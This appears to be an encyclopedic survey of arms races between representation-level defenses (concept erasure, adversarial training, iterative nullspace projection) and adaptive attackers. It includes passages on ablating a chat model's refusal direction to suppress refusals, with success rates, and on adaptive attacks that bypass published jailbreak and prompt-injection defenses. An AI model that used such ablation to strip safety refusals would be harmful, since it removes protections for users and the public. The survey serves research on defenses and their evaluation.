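# Arms races between representation-level defenses and adaptive adversaries

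## Basic notions of attack and defense on representations

Neural networks convert each input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transform them in steps to produce an output. Representation-level defenses act on the vectors between input and output. Developers use them to remove information that shouldn't affect a decision, such as a job applicant's gender, to keep a chat model refusing dangerous requests, or to keep a model's behaviour stable when somebody tampers with its internals. An attacker who can study the finished defense then looks for a way around it, and the developer may repair the defense and face another attempt. Researchers have studied this cycle in word vectors, text classifiers, chat models and image generators. Some defenses come with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can work, but many others failed as soon as an attacker examined them closely.

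### Vectors, directions and probes

A network computes in stages called layers. The *representation* of an input at a given layer is the vector of numbers, or activations, that the network computes for it there. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one such vector for every token. In OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model that Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied, the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the step as

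$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term transforms the result ($h'_\ell$) at each token separately. Every contribution stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it, so several layers can write the same information into the vector in different places.

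Many properties of an input show up as directions in this space. A direction is a vector $w$, and the dot product $h \cdot w$ measures how far a representation lies along it. To find a direction for a property, researchers often take the average representation of inputs that have the property and subtract the average for inputs that lack it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used this method to obtain refusal directions in three chat models from 32 prompts of each kind. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list features that instead lie on curved surfaces or across several interacting subspaces.

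Given a direction, removing it takes one line of algebra. *Projecting out* $w$ replaces $h$ by

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ and changes nothing at right angles to it. Applied to the activations of a running model, the operation goes by the name *directional ablation*.

A *probe* is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from representations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from their vectors. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use nonlinear combinations of them. High accuracy means that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise, so researchers usually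 retrain it on randomly assigned labels and compare the results. In a contest over a defense, it is more dangerous to conclude that information is absent because a probe failed, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

Suppose a layer represents each input with two numbers, with inputs of kind A at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and inputs of kind B at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A linear probe can tell the two kinds apart perfectly from the sign of the first number. Projecting out the direction (1, 0) sets that number to zero, so both kinds end up at the same two points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no classifier can tell them apart better than a coin toss. The second number, which may matter for some other task, is unchanged.

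Small changes to the layout spoil this result. If A is at (2, 1) and B is at (−2, −1), removing the first coordinate leaves A at +1 and B at −1, and a new linear probe can still separate them. Projecting out (2, 1) would have sent both points to the origin, but the defender could not tell from perfect accuracy along (1, 0) that the second coordinate also separated A from B. In another layout, A is at (2, ±1) and B is at (−2, ±3), so removing the first coordinate leaves A at ±1 and B at ±3. Both kinds then average zero, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression, the standard method, ends at a constant guess, while a probe that squares the remaining coordinate classifies every case correctly.

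### Erasure and protection

The contests come in two kinds, depending on which side wants to remove the signal. In *erasure*, the defender removes a signal and the attacker looks for what is left. Examples include hiding gender in the representations of a hiring classifier and removing hazardous knowledge from a language model, though in the second case the attacker may use brief retraining instead of a probe. In *protection*, the defender wants to keep a signal and the attacker tries to remove it. The usual example is refusal, where a chat model declines harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that ablating one direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals in chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. This ablation is a projection, the same operation defenders use in erasure. Adding the direction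 made the models refuse harmless requests.

A signal is redundant when it has several carriers and any one of them suffices if the others are gone. Redundancy therefore helps the attacker when the defender wants to erase the signal, and helps the defender when the goal is to keep it. If a signal has five carriers, the side trying to remove it must find all five, while the other side needs only one to survive.

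Real networks have shown both effects. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found gender in word vectors spread over dozens to hundreds of mutually perpendicular directions. Earlier erasure methods had removed a few hand-picked ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) illustrates the protective effect with attempts to ablate refusal in the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Ablating one candidate direction turned 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and ablating another turned none. Ablating a third removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the model's text incoherent. A defender can also try to create this spread deliberately. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small chat models to refuse and fully explain why. Directional ablation then lowered refusal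 rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in the untreated models.

These results concern attacks on a single direction, and they depend on how the attacker chooses it. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals and found that the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of other requests they should decline, such as incomplete questions or tasks beyond their abilities. When they derived the direction from prompts in all eleven of their refusal categories, ablating it suppressed refusal broadly. Some of the apparent protection from redundancy was therefore due to the attacker's narrow choice of prompts.

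### Attacker classes, guardedness and rounds

Whether a defense works depends on its *attacker class*, the set of attacks it is meant to withstand. In erasure, this may be all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. In protection, it may be every ablation of a single direction or every prompt up to some length. A description of the class also includes the attacker's access. An attacker with the model's weights can read and alter its activations, while one using a chat interface sees only text.

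For erasure there is an exact notion of success. Ravfogel and colleagues call a set of representations *guarded* for an attribute, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no member of the class predicts the attribute better than always guessing the most common value. *LEACE* (2023) states the condition in terms of expected loss, the average penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions. With $X$ the representation, $Z$ the attribute, $\mathcal V$ the attacker class and $\mathcal L$ the loss, guardedness requires

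$$\inf_{\eta \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E[\mathcal L(\eta(X), Z)] = \inf_{b}\, \mathbb E[\mathcal L(b, Z)].$$

The left side is the best any attacker in the class can do, and the right side is the best a constant guess $b$ can do. Whether guardedness holds depends on the choice of score. In the last toy layout, with A at ±1 and B at ±3, no linear predictor improves on a constant guess under logistic regression's loss, yet a simple cut-off at 2 classifies three quarters of the points correctly. *Linear guardedness* is guardedness against all linear predictors under convex losses, including logistic regression's, and *LEACE* proves that it holds exactly when every class has the same average representation.

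A defense that works against one class of classifiers may fail against a larger one. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied their erasure procedure to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Guardedness is also an average over the data, so, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, gender may be unrecoverable across people of all professions but recoverable among the nurses alone. The strictest version requires the representation to be statistically independent of the attribute, which defeats every classifier. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, observe that earlier nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether the attribute has been removed or has only become harder to recover.

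An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who knows the defense and optimises a new attack once the defense is final. A *fresh attacker* is the probe or attack that this opponent trains from scratch on the defended model. The probe used to build the defense can't replace it, because the defender tuned the defense against that probe. Ravfogel and colleagues recall earlier work in which newly trained classifiers, with the same architecture as the original probe, could often still extract an attribute that had seemed safe.

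In a *round*, the defender fixes a defense, the attacker optimises against it, and someone measures the result. If the defender then changes the defense, a new round begins, and the attacker again moves last.

### Testing the finished defense

The order of moves follows from what a defender claims. Write $s(a, d)$ for the success of attack $a$ against defense $d$: a probe's gain over guessing, say, or the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the behaviour the defense should prevent. A defender who calls $d$ robust against a class $\mathcal A$ claims that

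$$\max_{a \in \mathcal A} s(a, d)$$

is small. A *static* test runs some older attack $a_0$ and measures $s(a_0, d)$, which can never exceed the maximum and may lie far below it. Searching for the best attack after $d$ is in place gives a much closer estimate. It is still an estimate from below, since the search may have missed something better, and only a proof covers the whole class.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measures the gap between attackers who don't know about a defense and those who do in a neighbouring field, membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether particular data was used in training. Attacks are scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. A defense that deleted telltale tokens held an attacker unaware of the deletion to 0.548. Attackers who knew about it switched to other statistics and got back to 0.653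 and 0.694, because the defense had removed one feature but not the signal behind it.

Researchers learned adaptive testing from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradients, the slopes that attack algorithms follow, and did little to make the classifier itself more robust. Attacks using substitute gradients broke six of the seven completely and one in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses whose developers had tried adaptive testing rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and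 colleagues still circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined. Most of the developers had run adaptive tests, but often with an attack designed for an earlier defense.

The lesson has carried over only partly to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that newer defenses for tool-using agents were still tested mainly against fixed sets of attacks.

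Defenders fairly complain that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defense has to hold across models, datasets and attackers without making the model worse. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes this as a logical asymmetry in which defensive claims are implicitly universal and attack claims need only be existential. A defense that has been broken may therefore still have made attacks harder, and it matters how much an attack recovered and with what access and effort.

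### Three candidate answers

A long series of rounds may end because *the defender converges*. After some number of moves, no attacker in the class does better than guessing, and further rounds change nothing. This happens for erasure against linear attackers, where *LEACE* converges in a single step. The convergence lasts as long as the attacker stays inside the class.

In the first toy layout, one projection removed the signal and left an attacker nothing to find. The outlook may be worse for defenders of trained networks, whose representations are far richer than two numbers. The record of broken defenses suggests that in these networks *the signal always relocates*, meaning that every removal leaves it in another direction, layer, nonlinear pattern or input route, where an attacker who keeps looking will find it. Published breaks are weak evidence for "always", however, because failed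 attacks are seldom published.

The remaining answer is that *redundancy decides*. On this view, the outcome depends on how many carriers of any kind the signal has, and how many of them one side can remove before the model stops being useful. Unlike the other two answers, this one predicts that a widely spread signal should favour the attacker in erasure and the defender in protection, and that a concentrated signal should do the reverse. Redundancy is hard to measure because researchers mostly discover carriers by attacking. If they infer high redundancy from a successful attack on an erased concept, using that redundancy to explain the attack's success is circular, so a test of this answer needs a measure of spread taken before the attack.

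## Encoders trained against an adversary and attacked again

Developers can try to erase a concept from a network during training by training an attacker alongside it to recover the concept, and adjusting the network so that the attacker fails. This method doesn't require knowing where the concept is in the representation, and the attacker can be nonlinear. However, the attacker's accuracy often fell to chance during training even though a new attacker trained afterwards could still recover the concept.

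### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The *encoder* $h$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $h(x)$. A task classifier $c$ uses the representation to predict the label $y$ that the developer cares about, such as whether a tweet is cheerful. An adversary $a$, usually a small neural network, uses the same representation to predict the protected attribute $z$, such as the author's gender. With $L$ for the prediction loss, training aims at

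$$\min_{h,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\sum_i \big[L(c(h(x_i)), y_i) - \lambda\, L(a(h(x_i)), z_i)\big].$$

Training updates the adversary to lower its own loss, and the encoder to lower the task loss while raising the adversary's. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversary's loss in the encoder's objective.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to do all this in ordinary training. They wanted image classifiers trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another, so their adversary predicted which collection a picture came from. Between the encoder and the adversary they put a *gradient reversal layer*. On the forward pass it hands the representation on unchanged. On the backward pass, when the training algorithm works out how each parameter affects the loss, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$.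 The adversary updates normally, but the encoder's parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size. The minus sign inside the bracket pushes the encoder towards representations on which the adversary does worse.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used the same contest for fairness and privacy. Their loss is $\alpha C + \beta D + \gamma E$, where $C$ is the error in reconstructing the input from the representation, $D$ is the negative of the adversary's loss and $E$ is the task error. The loss needs $C$ and $E$ because an encoder trained on $D$ alone could give every input the same representation. They also proved that if no classifier in a class can tell two groups' representations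 apart, no classifier in that class can treat the groups differently on average. But the proof concerns the best classifier in the class, and they called it unrealistic to expect the adversary to become that good during training. Instead, they alternated single training steps between the two sides. They sometimes paused the adversary when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, because an adversary that is too good leaves the encoder with weak gradients.

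### A second attacker with the same architecture

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the adversary's score could be trusted. For race, they used a corpus of tweets labelled by a method that inferred race from the author's location and words. African-American English and Standard American English served as proxies for Black and white authors. For gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), they used tweets from 436 people whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. Each setting had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 for development, balanced so that guessing would score 50% on every label.

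The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The adversary scored about 50% in every setting. In the race and sentiment setting, its accuracy soon fell to that level and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the finished encoder's representations of the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%.

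| Attribute and task | Fresh attacker, ordinary encoder | Fresh attacker, adversarially trained encoder | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Race, mention | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Gender, mention | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Age, mention | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut the attacker's margin over guessing by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but by only about a sixth for gender.

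Overfitting does not explain the gap, because the encoder leaked demographic information even from its training tweets. Attackers trained and tested within that data scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the race attacker for the sentiment task reached 59.7%. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, later disputed how well such attacks generalise, reporting in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited* that the attacker for mention detection did poorly on new samples, even from the same domain. The two results concern different tasks, so both may be right. A leak confined to data already seen is less of a threat to the privacy of people outside that data, but the adversary's 49.0% still understated how much demographic information the encoder had kept.

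Elazar and Goldberg also examined which cues the attackers used. They trained ten attackers from different random starts. At least nine made the same prediction on 946 tweets, and that prediction was correct for 776 of them. Many of these tweets contained spellings such as "Naw" or dropped a verb, as in "She not texting or calling?" They also used rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words had received too few training updates to lose their association with one group. If so, part of the signal stayed where it was during training. But when they combined parts of a leaky and a cleaner encoder, most of the leakage came from the LSTM rather than the word vectors, so rare words can't fully explain it.

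### How an encoder can beat its adversary without erasing anything

A small example shows how the adversary's score can mislead. Suppose the representation has two numbers, with group A at (1, 0) and group B at (−1, 0). A linear adversary learns to use the first number and separates the groups perfectly. The encoder's next updates move A to (0, 1) and B to (0, −1). The adversary now gives everyone a probability of one half, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as random guessing. A new linear attacker trained on this representation would use the second number and separate the groups perfectly. The old adversary would also learn to use the second number after a few more updates, but the encoder may have moved the groups again by then. The encoder only has to defeat this one adversary, which starts each step from weights fitted to an earlier version of the encoder.

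The encoder can also shrink the difference between the groups. If it places them at (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01), the gradient for the adversary's weight on the second number is a hundred times smaller, so the adversary learns to use that number slowly. An attacker who rescales the numbers before training avoids this slowdown.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, give the general form of the problem. They work with altered data instead of hidden layers, but the algebra is the same. If $I(h;z)$ is the information the representation carries about the attribute, $H(z)$ the uncertainty about the attribute beforehand, and $L_a$ the adversary's average log loss, then

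$$I(h;z) = \big[H(z) - L_a\big] + \mathbb E_h\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(z\mid h)\,\|\,P_a(z\mid h)\big).$$

The bracket is the information the adversary has found. The last term is the information it has missed, measured by how far its predicted probabilities $P_a$ are from the true ones, and it can't be negative. Training pushes the bracket towards zero but doesn't itself limit the last term. In the example above, $H(z)$ and $L_a$ both equal $\ln 2$, so the bracket is zero and the adversary has missed all the information.

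### Stronger, restarted and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversarial training in several ways. They enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised $\lambda$, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once, each with a different random initialization. With five adversaries, a newly trained attacker's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task and from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender. For age, the lowest attacker accuracy was 53.2%, with $\lambda = 5$, but task accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 69.0%.

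No setting worked in every case. Two adversaries protected race less well than one, with the attacker reaching 57.4% accuracy, and tripling $\lambda$ raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%. With ten adversaries, the encoder couldn't learn the main task. Neither restarting the adversary every few passes nor giving it a head start helped, because a restarted adversary has to learn everything again and a head start is of little use once the encoder begins to change.

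The fixes worked less well on data where race was correlated with sentiment, as protected attributes often are with outcomes in real records. Training against a standard adversary reduced a newly trained attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, and training against five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%. The encoders trained against larger adversaries all leaked more than the one trained against the standard adversary.

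The members of a plain ensemble may also all learn the same cue. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) adds a penalty that pushes the adversaries' hidden representations to be perpendicular to one another, so that each should identify the attribute in a different way. The method still covers only the cues that a fixed number of adversaries find. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) notes that a strong adversary may uncover what training against a weak one left behind, and suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

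### Recovering censored attributes from images, text and records

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) extended the attack beyond tweets, using seven datasets in which the task and the sensitive attribute were only weakly correlated or had no obvious connection. One task, for example, was to predict a face's gender while hiding the person's identity. Their fresh attacker had the same architecture as the training adversary, with two hidden layers, and was trained on a separate labelled set half the size of the training data.

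They also built a second attack, called *de-censoring*. The attacker trains an uncensored network to predict the sensitive attribute, then fits a one-layer transformation that approximates that network's representation of each input from the censored one. A classifier then predicts the attribute from the result. The transformation's only input is the censored representation, so whatever it recovers must still have been there.

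| Dataset: task / sensitive attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Censored | De-censored | Task accuracy, before → after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: mortality risk / age | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 84.3% → 80.2% |
| UTKFace: gender / race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 90.4% → 90.2% |
| FaceScrub: gender / identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% | 98.8% → 97.9% |
| Places365: indoor or outdoor / scene type | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
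| Twitter: age / author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 76.2% → 58.0% |
| Yelp: review score / author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% | 57.8% → 56.8% |
| PIPA: identity / same photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | not reported | 77.3% → 52.0% |

Censoring nearly worked on PIPA, but it lost a third of the task accuracy. On Places365 it removed much of the scene information with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, either censoring had little effect or de-censoring reversed most of it. On FaceScrub, de-censoring recovered the sensitive attribute better than the attack on the uncensored network did, perhaps because its target features came from a network trained to recognise identity. Raising $\lambda$ didn't help, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the sensitive attribute easier to recover. Earlier work had reported much lower recovery, but Song and Shmatikov point out that this was measured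 with logistic regression, a weaker attacker than the one used in training.

Two further experiments show the limits of censoring. A developer can only censor attributes that vary in the training data, yet gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race still produced representations that revealed race about 61% of the time, almost as often as a classifier trained on all races. Censoring one layer also left information in others. After Song and Shmatikov censored the last hidden layer of the FaceScrub model at moderate strength, an attacker who fine-tuned the model from its third layer identified people 7.4 percentage points more accurately than one who trained a new network on the same small dataset. Censoring the first layer mostly blocked this reuse, but it lowered task accuracy by 1.7 to 4.5 points at moderate strengths and by 45 points at full strength.

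Song and Shmatikov conclude that some tasks may be impossible to learn without features that also reveal sensitive attributes. Their evidence better fits a redundant signal that is present in several layers from the start than one that moves when attacked. It doesn't prove that removal is impossible, because every censored network in these tests was trained with only a small adversary or one alternative penalty.

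### Where the method stands

Tests with newer methods have found the same gap. Chen and colleagues trained six adversarial defenses to hide gender and identity in motion-sensor data, and scored attackers on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is the accuracy possible without protection. For gender, the defenders' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18, while fresh attackers scored between 56 and 66. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran 110,000 automated model searches, in addition to 225,000 other model fits, to look for sensitive information in supposedly fair representations. They found serious problems in methods that neither add randomness nor round their numbers. Such methods can shrink a difference, as in the example above, without removing it.

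Papers from 2026 also found that adversarial training left protected information recoverable. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested it on chest X-rays with DANN, the gradient-reversal method named in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Probes still predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.95, against 0.98 for ordinary training. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which covers vectors exported from language models that summarise text, adversarial training lowered a gender probe's accuracy from 76.9% to 70.0% with little change in summary quality. That probe was only a logistic regression, weaker than the two-layer adversary used in training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise found partial suppression, and increasing the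 adversary's pressure didn't always reduce leakage.

Some developers may want only partial suppression. Parikh and colleagues point out that when a disease is more common in one group, predictions from a representation with no trace of group membership must include errors. If the disease rates are $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least $|\pi_0 - \pi_1|$. They suspect that the benefits earlier studies credited to removing demographic information arose because the removal had failed.

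Researchers judge adversarial training more harshly when developers need the attribute gone. *BLIND* (2022) found it too unstable to use as a baseline, and Simai and colleagues still describe it as often incomplete. Many researchers have moved to other approaches, including iterative nullspace projection, which removes one linear direction after another, and kernel methods that penalise statistical dependence directly. Chen and colleagues replace each recording with another, chosen at random with learned probabilities. On recordings of spoken digits, their method held a gender classifier to 79.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 80%, and kept digit recognition at 96.7%. Accuracy at identifying the speaker, which they had hoped to preserve, fell from 98.6% to 49.8%.

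## Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a concept from the representations of a trained, frozen encoder. In adversarial training, by contrast, the encoder can change how it represents the concept while the adversary is still learning to detect it. With INLP, the defender trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations, deletes the direction the classifier used, and trains another classifier from scratch on what is left. The defender repeats this until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Each classifier simulates a linear attack, so the defender can remove the information such an attack would use before a real attacker tries it. The process always ends, but it may delete much besides the concept.

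### The algorithm and its guarantees

Ravfogel and colleagues start with a set of representations $X$, labels $Z$ for the concept and a maximum number of rounds $n$. The projection matrix $P$ begins as the identity, which changes nothing. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier $W$ to predict $Z$ from the projected representations $PX$.
2. Find the nullspace of $W$, which contains every vector $x$ with $Wx = 0$. The classifier scores all of these vectors alike, so it can't tell them apart.
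3. Compute the matrix $P_N$ that moves each vector to the nearest point in that nullspace.
4. Replace $P$ by $P_N P$ and project the data again.

The loop stops when a new classifier performs at chance or after a set number of rounds. For a label with two values, $W$ is a single vector $w$, and step 3 projects out $w$. With $k$ classes, $W$ has a row for each class, and one round can remove up to $k$ directions. A similar loop can strengthen refusal in chat models.

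For binary attributes, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that successive classifiers are perpendicular to one another. If training starts from $w = 0$ and uses gradient descent on a convex loss, each update adds a multiple of some input vector to $w$. From the second round on, every input is perpendicular to the first classifier $w_1$. Since $w_2$ is a weighted sum of these inputs, $w_2 \cdot w_1 = 0$. The same argument applies to later rounds. The order of the projections therefore doesn't matter, and applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once. This makes the final $P$ a projection onto the vectors perpendicular to every classifier.

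Each round lowers the dimension of the data by at most one, so data that span $r$ dimensions still span at least $r - n$ after $n$ rounds. A round changes the distance between two points by at most the difference between their components along $w$, so two words with the same gender component stay the same distance apart.

The loop must end because any classifier that beats a constant guess must use a direction along which the remaining data still vary, and the projection permanently removes that direction. After at most $r$ rounds, every representation is the zero vector and a classifier can only guess. A defense that reduces everything to zero is useless, so the guarantee is of little use unless the loop stops early.

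Real training doesn't always meet the conditions of the proof. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recompute $P$ from all the classifiers found so far instead of multiplying the matrices one by one. This gives a valid projection even when the classifiers aren't exactly perpendicular, and it keeps rounding errors from building up.

### Gender in word vectors

The main test used the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues ranked these words by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". They labeled the 7,500 words at the "he" end male-biased, the 7,500 at the "she" end female-biased, and 7,500 near the middle neutral. The classifier in each round was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between classes.

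After 35 rounds of projection, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. An SVM with a radial kernel, also nonlinear, did no better than guessing, so testing with it alone would not have revealed the leak.

Choosing directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier scored 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man". The two groups also stopped forming separate clusters. Some gender bias survived in the words' neighbourhoods, however. The correlation between a profession's gender bias and the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that leaned the same way fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

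### Fairer classifiers and their cost

To make a trained classifier ignore a protected attribute, Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on the vectors that enter its last layer, then retrained only that layer. Because an attribute can be guarded over a whole dataset but still be predictable within one task class, such as one profession, they trained each round's attribute classifier on examples from a single class. They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the main classifier is right on examples with a given correct answer.

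In their first experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues reused Elazar and Goldberg's task of predicting the sentiment of tweets, with race as the protected attribute. They varied the share of happy tweets by Black authors from 50% to 80%, with the opposite imbalance among sad tweets. The second experiment used 393,423 short biographies from the web. The classifier predicted which of 28 professions each person had, and the protected attribute was gender. The biographies came in three representations: word counts, summed FastText word vectors, and vectors from the language model BERT.

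| Data | Task accuracy, before → after INLP | Gap, before → after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| Tweets, 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| Tweets, 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| Tweets, 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |
| Biographies, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| Biographies, FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| Biographies, BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

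INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by five to six points. It needed 150 classifiers for FastText and 300 for BERT. For BERT, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470, so the classifier still did relatively better on women in professions where women were common.

Accuracy fell more on unbalanced tweets, where some loss is unavoidable because race and sentiment are correlated. But results on the balanced tweets show that a classifier can reach about 75% accuracy from sentiment features alone, so the drop to 66–67% suggests that INLP removed some of those features too. In the 80% setting, most of the loss came late. Accuracy barely fell during the first 180 rounds while the gap narrowed greatly, so a defender can stop early and accept a somewhat larger gap.

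### One concept in one round or two

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent standard normal numbers. The label is the sign of $S$, and $N$ has nothing to do with it. The representation has two features,

$$X_a = (S + aN,\; N),$$

where $a$ sets how much of $N$ leaks into the first feature.

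With $a = 0$, the features are $S$ and $N$. A linear classifier learns the direction $(1, 0)$, the projection deletes $S$, and a new classifier performs at chance. INLP stops after one round and leaves $N$ intact.

With $a = 1$ the features are $S+N$ and $N$. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is $w = (1, -1)$. This gives $X \cdot w = S$ and a perfect score. Projecting out $w$ produces

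$$(S+N,\; N) - \frac{S}{2}(1, -1) = \left(\frac{S+2N}{2},\; \frac{S+2N}{2}\right).$$

Both features now equal half of $S + 2N$, which still contains $S$. The correlation between $S$ and $S+2N$ is $1/\sqrt5$. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so a new classifier that uses the sign of $S+2N$ is right about 64.8% of the time. The second round deletes the direction $(1,1)$ and leaves $(0,0)$ for every input, so neither the label nor $N$ can be recovered.

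Setting the first feature to zero would have been enough, because the result, $(0, N)$, contains no information about $S$. INLP deletes a different direction because it removes the one that best predicts the label. The average representations of the two classes differ only along $(1, 0)$, but the classifier also puts weight on the second feature to cancel the noise in the first.

After the first projection, the remaining coordinate is proportional to $aS + (1+a^2)N$, and the leftover accuracy is highest at $a = 1$. At $a = 0.25$, this accuracy is about 57%, so a defender who tolerates accuracy up to 60% would stop after one round.

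### What the number of rounds measures

Changing $a$ neither adds nor removes information. Subtracting $N$ from $S+N$ recovers $S$, so a linear classifier does equally well on $(S+N, N)$ and $(S, N)$. In each case the label depends on one number, and deleting one direction is enough to hide it. Yet INLP takes one round when $a=0$ and two otherwise. The number of rounds therefore depends on the coordinates in which the network stores the information, and is not a count of the directions the concept occupies.

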